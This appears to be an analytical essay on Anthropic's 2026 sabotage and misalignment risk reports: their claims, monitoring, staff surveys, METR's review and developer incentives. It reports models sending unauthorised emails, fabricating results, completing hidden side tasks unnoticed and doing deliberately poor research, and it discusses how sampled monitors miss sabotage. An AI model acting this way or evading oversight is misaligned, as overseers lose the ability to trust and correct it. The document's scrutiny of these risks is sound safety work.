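Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI model, on its own initiative, using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems or with decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might distort the results. This wouldn't kill anyone directly, but it would lead the company to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and on its use inside Anthropic, where models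 get powerful forms of access earliest.

The argument rests on four claims:

1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Tests and monitoring found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too weak at hidden reasoning and at long, complex plans to do great harm while the safeguards are in place.

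For the first claim, Anthropic relies mostly on experience with its earlier models. Many people had used them, sometimes for important work, and nobody had seen signs of a consistent hidden goal. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledges that this reasoning works only when the previous model was nearly as capable as the new one, so it doesn't extend to all future models. This argument has the same structure as NASA's appeal to earlier flights, but Anthropic at least states when it stops applying.

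In the tests behind the second claim, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent emails without permission to complete a task and sometimes made up results when a software tool failed. Anthropic attributed this behavior to eagerness to finish the assigned task and found no evidence that the model was concealing a deeper goal.

A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well in tests, so the second claim provides little assurance without the third. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task, and the model succeeded in 18% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would succeed three times in a row about 0.6% of the time. But a model that chose its moments carefully could do better, and Anthropic doesn't consider the test strong evidence. Another test was meant to measure whether a model could misbehave so rarely that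 testers would miss it. Anthropic failed to bring out the model's full ability on that test and has little confidence in the result. The test therefore doesn't settle whether a model could avoid detection this way, as a careful saboteur would try to do.

Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor found the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that did poor research on purpose, a form of sabotage that worries Anthropic. In later exercises, the auditor identified all four models with subtler faults, and a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company. All of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the three trained for sabotage had not been trained to conceal it.

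To test the fourth claim, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its original wording probably did not contain a hidden code. Tests of its ability to do AI research were less useful because Opus 4.6 had reached the top score on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### What monitoring adds

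In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered at least 10% of the prompts from most employees who used its coding tool. Employees also reviewed code before adding it to shared systems. Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and gave no figure for how often the safeguards as a whole would stop sabotage.

Monitoring a sample of a model's actions is more likely to catch sabotage that takes many acts than sabotage that takes few. Suppose a monitor examines one action in ten and recognises half of the sabotage it examines, so each act has a 5% chance of discovery. The chance of discovering a plan is then 99.4% if it needs 100 separate acts, but only 5% if it needs one. Anthropic argues that plans with few acts require difficult ones, which Opus 4.6 would probably fail at. The case for low risk therefore weakens as models become more reliable at difficult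 tasks, even if the monitoring stays the same.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to eight pathways, which range from doing safety research badly on purpose to influencing a government's decisions. For each one, it rated the factors that reduce the risk as weak, moderate or strong:

| Factor | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seems to have no inclination to do it | 3 pathways | 5 pathways | 0 |
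| Monitoring and related safeguards | 0 | 5 pathways | 3 pathways |

Anthropic never rates monitoring as a strong factor, so the verdict depends more on the evidence about what Opus 4.6 is inclined to do than on Anthropic's ability to stop it. Anthropic gives no rule for turning its ratings into the verdict "very low but not negligible", so another analyst could accept every rating and choose a different label.

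Anthropic listed developments that would cast doubt on the analysis. One was a new method that let a model fail less than half as often on a sabotage test. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time on the side-task test, so a success rate above 59% would meet this condition. Another was a new model whose reasoning had improved by at least as much as leading models improved in three months of early 2025. Such conditions are useful because outsiders can later check whether they have been met. They also show that such a verdict doesn't last long. By 7 April, Anthropic had published a separate assessment of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

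### The August formula

In its next full report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. This time it expressed the argument about misalignment as a formula. It divided misalignment into three kinds and multiplied three quantities for each:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

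The total is the sum over the three kinds. "Known" misalignment means forms that Anthropic has reason to think exist, such as the overeagerness described above. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear in a broad range of situations, so that testers should normally come across it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic gave most of the quantities a verbal rating and supported each rating with a numbered claim:

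| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | Rated with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

Two further claims limit what the formula has to cover. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways include enough of the ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that a person or another AI system creates on purpose is low.

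The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines these claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He points out that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure most of its parts. He also rejects Claim 7, because a company that has prepared for eight listed dangers has learned little about whether it is ready for an unlisted one. Reactor analysts faced the same problem, since a fault tree contains only the failures that somebody has thought of.

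The definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's stated principles for the model. In February, Anthropic had included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes work as a possible cause of sabotage, so the two verdicts don't cover quite the same threat.

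### A worked example

The following numbers are invented only to illustrate the method, and Anthropic has published nothing equivalent. "Harm" is the chance that the misalignment leads to a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and the period is one year.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.02% |
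| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Total | | | | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

The breakdown helps show which disagreements matter. Mowshowitz, for instance, disputes Claim 6, arguing that pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely to be under control. If he is right and the unmitigated fraction is 100% instead of 50%, the total rises from 0.04% to 0.06%. The increase is small because the example assumes that pervasive misalignment is very improbable. If its probability were 5%, the same change would raise the total from 0.52% to 1.02%.

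### If models can hide misconduct

The most important claim in the August argument is Claim 1, which is not part of the formula. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It serves much the same purpose as the third and fourth claims in the February argument. Anthropic concludes from a lack of observed misconduct that serious misconduct is rare, and this inference holds only if the models couldn't have concealed such misconduct. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

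In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, the models can hide misconduct. Clean test results are then much weaker evidence of how common misalignment is, so both unknown kinds become more probable. The monitors miss more, so a larger fraction of the harm remains. Context-dependent misalignment also becomes more harmful, because its harm was rated low partly because the models were expected to make mistakes and get caught.

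| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 5% | 20% | 90% | 0.90% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 30% | 5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Total | | | | 1.70%, or 1 in 59 |

The total is more than 40 times higher than before, and no single change accounts for this. Raising only the probability of pervasive misalignment to 5% would multiply the total by 13, and raising only the three unmitigated fractions would multiply it by about 3.5. The rest comes from several quantities being wrong together, a common-cause failure like the fire that disables both of a reactor's cooling pumps.

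Even a small doubt about Claim 1 can therefore account for most of the estimated risk. If Anthropic were 95% sure of the claim, the overall risk in this example would be 0.95 × 0.04% + 0.05 × 1.70%, or about 0.12%. That is about three times the first total, and more than two thirds of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. An analyst who used the best guess for each quantity would miss most of the risk.

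Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he objects that most of the evidence for it comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them, so poor results on tests of concealment are weaker evidence than poor results on a chemistry exam. Anthropic lists among its concerns that it may have misjudged these capabilities. It also has some evidence from the models' internals and from ordinary use, which is harder for a model to fake than test results.

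The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. By August, automatic monitors covered much more of Anthropic's internal use than they had in February. A further filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaving researchers about 50 cases to read each week, but in two of the trials it also discarded most of the real misconduct. Anthropic also did not notice that models in one set of tests had unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Nothing suggests that the models concealed this access, so the episode counts against the "unmitigated" ratings more than against Claim 1.

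### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic's labels for misalignment or sabotage changed as follows:

| Date | Models | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Low, corrected to very low |
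| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The April label comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The June entry concerns a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the card's executive summary to match a later section. The mismatch looks like an editing mistake, but a reader of the original card could not tell which word was wrong. If each word had a number attached, the reader might have been able to tell from the evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the label to "low" in August and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

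Anthropic does not appear to have tied either label to a probability. When it introduced the reports in February, it wrote that they would "quantify risk", but it gives its verdicts in words. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would lean towards "medium". People also use the words loosely. In its review of the 2025 report, METR wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", although Anthropic had written "very low".

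Other fields do define such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. Someone used to that scale could reasonably read "very low" as anything up to 10%, while an aviation engineer might expect something closer to one in a billion.

The February report does give a number for the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could increase the chance of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. The absolute increase depends on how likely a catastrophe already was, which Anthropic doesn't state. Suppose two readers agree that there is a 1% chance of successful sabotage. If one thinks the world already faces a 10% risk of catastrophe, the sabotage adds 0.05 percentage points (1% × 50% × 10%). If the other starts from 0.1%, it adds 0.0005 points. An employee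 with a p(doom) of 10% therefore has reason to consider the same sabotage a hundred times as harmful as a sceptic at 0.1% does, even if both accept all of Anthropic's evidence about the model.

Anthropic does use numbers for capabilities. In August it reported that Model 2 could diagnose 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from its own past research, and it estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers who disagree with that threshold can still see how far Model 2 is from it, but the label "low" doesn't show how close the risk is to the next label up.

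The August label also combines the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate. Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader can't tell from the label which of the two changed, so Lohn's distinction between a probability and the ignorance behind it would have helped. Mowshowitz also points out that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and that risk is part of the total. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" if the words mean the same thing throughout.

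A verdict can also be wrong because the safeguards were not what the developer believed. In August, Anthropic raised one of its February verdicts on chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In the meantime, Anthropic had found a gap in its safeguards, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

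Anthropic wrote the rules for what these reports must contain. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered. For each threat, Anthropic must describe its evidence and safeguards and analyse the remaining risk. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't require a probability or define labels such as "low risk".

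Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy provides for outside review in some circumstances. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, analysed the policy's third version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

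The third version, from February 2026, also changed what Anthropic promises. The company had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models or influence the other developers.

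The argument has some force, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that a company with a commercial interest in continuing is poorly placed to make. Any other developer could make the same argument. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

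The separation makes the difference between absolute and marginal risk more important. Anthropic's reports address both, but for absolute risk the company considers the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. This is narrower than the industry's actual risk because it leaves out the added risk from less careful developers.

Suppose there are five developers, and the risks of their models causing a catastrophe this year are independent, at 0.1% for Anthropic's models and 1% for those of each other developer.

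| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's marginal risk | Total with Anthropic minus total without it | 0.1% |
| Absolute risk as Anthropic defines it | 1 − 0.999⁵ | 0.5% |
| Actual risk from all five developers | 1 − 0.999 × 0.99⁴ | 4.0% |

In February, Anthropic judged both the marginal and the absolute risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". In this example, both judgments could be true while the world faced a 4% risk. An employee who puts the risk from AI as a whole at several percent is estimating something closer to the bottom row.

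The policy has a safeguard against using marginal risk to obscure a high overall risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. But the executives who want to proceed also decide whether the risk is high enough for these rules to apply, and the policy doesn't define "high" numerically either.

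### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's procedure centres on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI's staff report on the model's abilities and safeguards, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

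OpenAI thus quantifies the severity of the harm but not its probability. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public, and before large-scale internal use if the model has certain advanced abilities in AI research. The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the framework doesn't define "acceptable"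 as a probability.

Neither framework calls for the company to publish an estimate of the overall catastrophic risk from all its models. In its review of Anthropic's new policy, GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt risk reports too. Until the companies use comparable measures, readers cannot rank them by their verdicts. The same model with the same chance of causing a catastrophe could be "very low risk" at Anthropic, "High capability" with sufficient safeguards at OpenAI, and past a critical level with an acceptable safety case at Google DeepMind.

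## The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be "very low", based mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the level of ability that would cause concern. Five of the 16 had at first answered that the model had reached that level, or probably would within three months.

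The fear behind this verdict is that AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself, until one country gained an overwhelming lead or people lost control of the technology. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how likely that was, so the company argued instead that Opus 4.6 could not set off such a process if it was not close to doing the work of Anthropic's researchers. According to the model's system card, a model would cross the capability threshold if it could take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company.

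Anthropic had designed automated tests that a model below the threshold should fail, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, it used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. On tasks based on the company's own research, the model scored 0.61, and Anthropic would have ruled the threshold out if the score had been below 0.6. Passing did not prove that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because the tests were short and well defined, while a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks. But the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic surveyed its staff.

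### How five answers became none

Anthropic asked technical staff in a survey whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure teams. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about it.

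| Answer | Respondents at first |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who chose the higher answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. For example, some thought the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The system card gives the first answers and describes the follow-up, but the risk report's table, which supports the verdict, contains only the final result.

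Anthropic had good reason to ask people about contradictory answers, but it asked only those who had chosen an answer above the lowest. Suppose four of the 16 respondents had misread the question. Two of the five who chose a higher answer should have chosen the lowest, and two of the 11 who chose the lowest should have chosen a higher one. The correct count of higher answers is still five, but if Anthropic questions only the original five people, it finds only two of the four mistakes and reports three higher answers.

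Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without any follow-up. It had expected a model that met the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, and five out of 16 arguably falls short of that. But it had set no cut-off in advance, so outsiders can't tell how many positive answers would have changed its conclusion.

### METR's objections

METR examined this part of the risk report, including the survey questions and other unpublished material. In May 2026 it published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which rates each objection by severity. A "significant" objection makes a claim meaningfully less certain but does not overturn the main conclusion.

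| Objection to the survey | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every probability below 50% | Significant |
| People judge AI's effect on their own work poorly | Significant |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
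| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

One of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it is a reason to exclude the answer, not to change it. METR said the published summary wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

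The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and it told staff at the start of the survey that their answers were a main input to that decision. The most important question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in telling staff the purpose, but suspected that the wording would nudge them towards underrating the model.

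METR also considered whether the follow-up had pressured the five. People may feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. Mowshowitz asked in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

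Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. An AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. The conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it emerged only after Anthropic published the report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the participants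 and to add that the survey question was about "modest" improvements.

### When 40% counts as "none"

Suppose all 16 respondents believe there is a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Each chooses the lowest answer, "below 50%". None of these answers is surprising, so the company doesn't contact any of the respondents. It reports that no participant thinks the model meets the threshold, which is literally true because the question was whether this was more likely than not. The published result would be the same if all 16 believed the chance was 1%.

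The difference matters for the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace researchers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What all 16 privately believe | Published result | Implied risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that the model meets the threshold | None think it does | 1 in 10,000 |
| 40% chance that the model meets the threshold | None think it does | 1 in 250 |

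Mowshowitz argued that 50% was the wrong cutoff. He thought someone who sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed a safety threshold should treat it as crossed, because the purpose is to rule the danger out, not merely to find it unlikely. He still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it had, and he found it plausible that the model was close to the threshold but not past it.

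How low the line should be depends partly on what happens if the company gets it wrong. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic's policy required it to meet a security standard, which it already applied to Opus 4.6, and to make an affirmative case about misaligned models. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report to that standard anyway, so for those purposes a wrong answer would have mattered little. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that under the original commitments Anthropic would probably have had to halt development temporarily. The "very low" verdict on automated research had no such safeguards behind it, because it depended directly on the model's lack of ability.

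The sample of 16 people was also very small, though a larger one would not have fixed the answer options. If 17% of the staff would have chosen a higher answer, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

### Can people judge what AI does for their work?

METR's doubts about self-assessment come from its own experiments. In 2025 it had 16 experienced open-source programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

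The slowdown result is out of date, since the programmers were using the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported a second round, in which programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. By then, many programmers were reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The evidence that people misjudge their own speed has held up better. In comments published in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR said it suspected that Anthropic's employees had overestimated how much an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped them.

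The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them. If Anthropic's staff had the same bias, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and the company's conclusion would be more secure than the survey suggested. But predicting what a model could do with better tools is a different task from estimating time saved, and METR was most sceptical of those predictions, especially from people who had spent little time with the model. In the code-speed test, experimental tools more than doubled the model's best result, from 190 times faster to 427. A respondent who did not know about those tools could easily have underrated the model.

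### A better survey

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a record of how much each person had used the model, and either a "below 1%" option or a free choice of percentage. These can be combined with the precautions used in formal elicitation:

1. Choose people at random from all technical staff who have used the model for at least, say, 20 hours. Sample size need not be an obstacle: METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI in early 2026.
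2. Give the survey a neutral title. Ask for the probability that, by a stated date, the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher in the respondent's area, and list what that work includes. Ask separately for the probability that it could double the pace of research without replacing anyone.
3. Accept any number from 0% to 100%, including fractions of a percent.
4. Have someone with no part in the release decision collect the answers and keep them sealed until everyone has replied.
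5. Send everyone the same clarification and let everyone revise. Keep both numbers and the reason for any change, and leave missing answers blank.
6. Decide before the survey opens what average would make the company treat the threshold as crossed.

The following results are invented, but they would have produced the real survey's first-round split of 11 people below 50% and five above it.

| Respondents | First answer | Answer after clarification |
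|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | None |

Among the 15 people who answered twice, the average falls from about 25% to 9.5%. If the one person who didn't answer again still believed 90%, the average would be about 15%. A company with a 5% limit would have to treat it as crossed at any of these averages, even though nobody's second answer was above 50%. Readers could also see that the whole fall came from five people and could judge their reasons.

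This design would not make the answers accurate. Employees share much of the same information, and some may worry that a high number will delay a product. Sealing the answers reduces the influence of colleagues and managers, but not of an employee's own stake in the company. Adding a few questions whose answers will be known within three months, such as whether the model will finish a particular project unaided, and checking the responses then would at least help.

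### What Anthropic asked about later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up, though it suspected that following up would have lowered the numbers.

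Five of the 18 answers for Mythos Preview were higher, almost the same share as the initial five of 16 for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview much more capable. The samples are too small for a firm comparison, but the survey seems to have barely distinguished the two models. Anthropic described the result as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that this was the wrong test, because the same answers were also consistent with the model being one.

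By then the survey had a smaller role. Anthropic had changed the threshold from replacing one junior researcher to replacing its entire research staff, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Its main evidence was now daily experience with the model, which the Responsible Scaling Officer judged by talking to employees and observing their work. Employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, since research also needs computing power and saved time doesn't always lead to discoveries.

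Anthropic also checked several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. This supports the view that follow-up can correct honest mistakes. The follow-up was again one-sided, as Anthropic acknowledged, because it covered only the positive claims.

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no new staff survey. Anthropic again relied most on day-to-day use to conclude that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It supported this conclusion with its test on past engineering problems, its measures of the pace of progress, and an assessment by METR, which found the model still below expert level on tasks that needed the most judgment. The outside evidence had improved since February, but the staff evidence had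 become harder to check, because an officer's impression, unlike a survey, has no set question or count of answers.

### How far the shuttle comparison goes

Anthropic's staff could see on the survey form what the company expected, and five of them discussed their answers with the company afterwards. The three shuttle engineers Feynman questioned wrote down their estimates before they heard their manager's. That procedure, though improvised in a meeting, was better at keeping the answers independent.

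Another difference is that the shuttle engineers estimated the chance of a disaster, while Anthropic's employees judged what a model could do. An employee who thought the model could replace a researcher might still have considered a catastrophe very unlikely, so the survey answers are not a hidden risk estimate that the company overruled. The five also revised their own views, according to Anthropic, whereas Morton Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

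Outsiders also learned of the weaknesses much sooner. Anthropic published the first answers with the model, and METR's criticism appeared about three months later, without an accident to prompt it. A closer parallel is the manager who left out the analysts' uncertainty about the foam strike on Columbia. Anthropic's summary likewise didn't mention the five first answers or the missing one, and the verdict was based on that summary.

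## Incentives to state a lower or a higher number

Anthropic followed up its survey on Claude Opus 4.6 by questioning only the employees whose answers implied more risk. The company had a reason to want a lower count, because its policy imposed heavy burdens if the model crossed the threshold, but nobody has shown that this motivated the choice. Developers and their staff also have reasons to state high numbers, such as publicity and support for safety research. Pressure toward low numbers mostly affects verdicts on present models, and pressure toward high numbers mostly affects forecasts about future AI.

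### When crossing a line is expensive

Until February 2026, many people understood Anthropic's policy to mean that it would pause if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before strong enough safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought a model might well cross those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause or something close to one, so declaring that a model had crossed them could have been extremely damaging to the company. Despite the pressure, he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

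Karnofsky was well placed to notice the pressure, and admitting to it does not flatter his employer. But he was also arguing for removing the burdensome consequences, and he used the pressure as part of his argument. His assurance that the judgments were reasonable is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because people are bad at detecting their own bias.

This kind of pressure can change a result without anyone lying. In an invented example, a company must delay a model if the estimated chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1% a year. Four teams each estimate one quantity, and the company multiplies the results. Every team knows that a high result would delay the model, and each settles on a figure one fifth lower than it otherwise would have.

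| Quantity | Unshaded | One fifth lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough to help | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that somebody tries to misuse it this way | 20% | 16% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 8% |
| Chance that the attempt then causes a catastrophe | 20% | 16% |
| Total | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The unshaded total is twice the limit, and the shaded total is below it. A reviewer who checked the teams one by one would probably find nothing wrong, since an honest expert could easily have said 8% instead of 10%. But all four errors are in the same direction. If each team were instead equally likely to be a fifth too high or too low, the total would fall below the limit only when all four were too low, which happens one time in 16.

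Developers sometimes report findings that work against their interests. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI's framework calls for stopping further development of a model that reaches "Critical" capability. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledges that the company nevertheless gave its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity in 2026. Neither case fully tests the pressure to understate risk. Anthropic could add its new protections without a pause, and OpenAI made its finding after its AI agents had broken into another company's servers, when a lower rating would have been hard to defend.

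Anthropic's new policy no longer implies that the company will pause unilaterally. Karnofsky expects this to make its risk reports more honest, since a bad result now has fewer automatic consequences and the company therefore has less motive to shade its findings. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees about the honesty but objects that the policy no longer contains any mechanism that would block a release. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" six months after the change, as Karnofsky's argument would predict, but the security incidents of that summer could explain the rise just as well.

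### The argument from competition

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would reliably alert governments. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high, and he thinks most people would see a pause then as a false alarm.

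Even if he is right, this justifies continuing despite a high risk, but not calling the risk low. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped develop in 2023, allowed a developer to continue because of its rivals but required it to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language. Without such a frank admission, a company that has decided to continue has a motive to justify its decision by rating the risk low.

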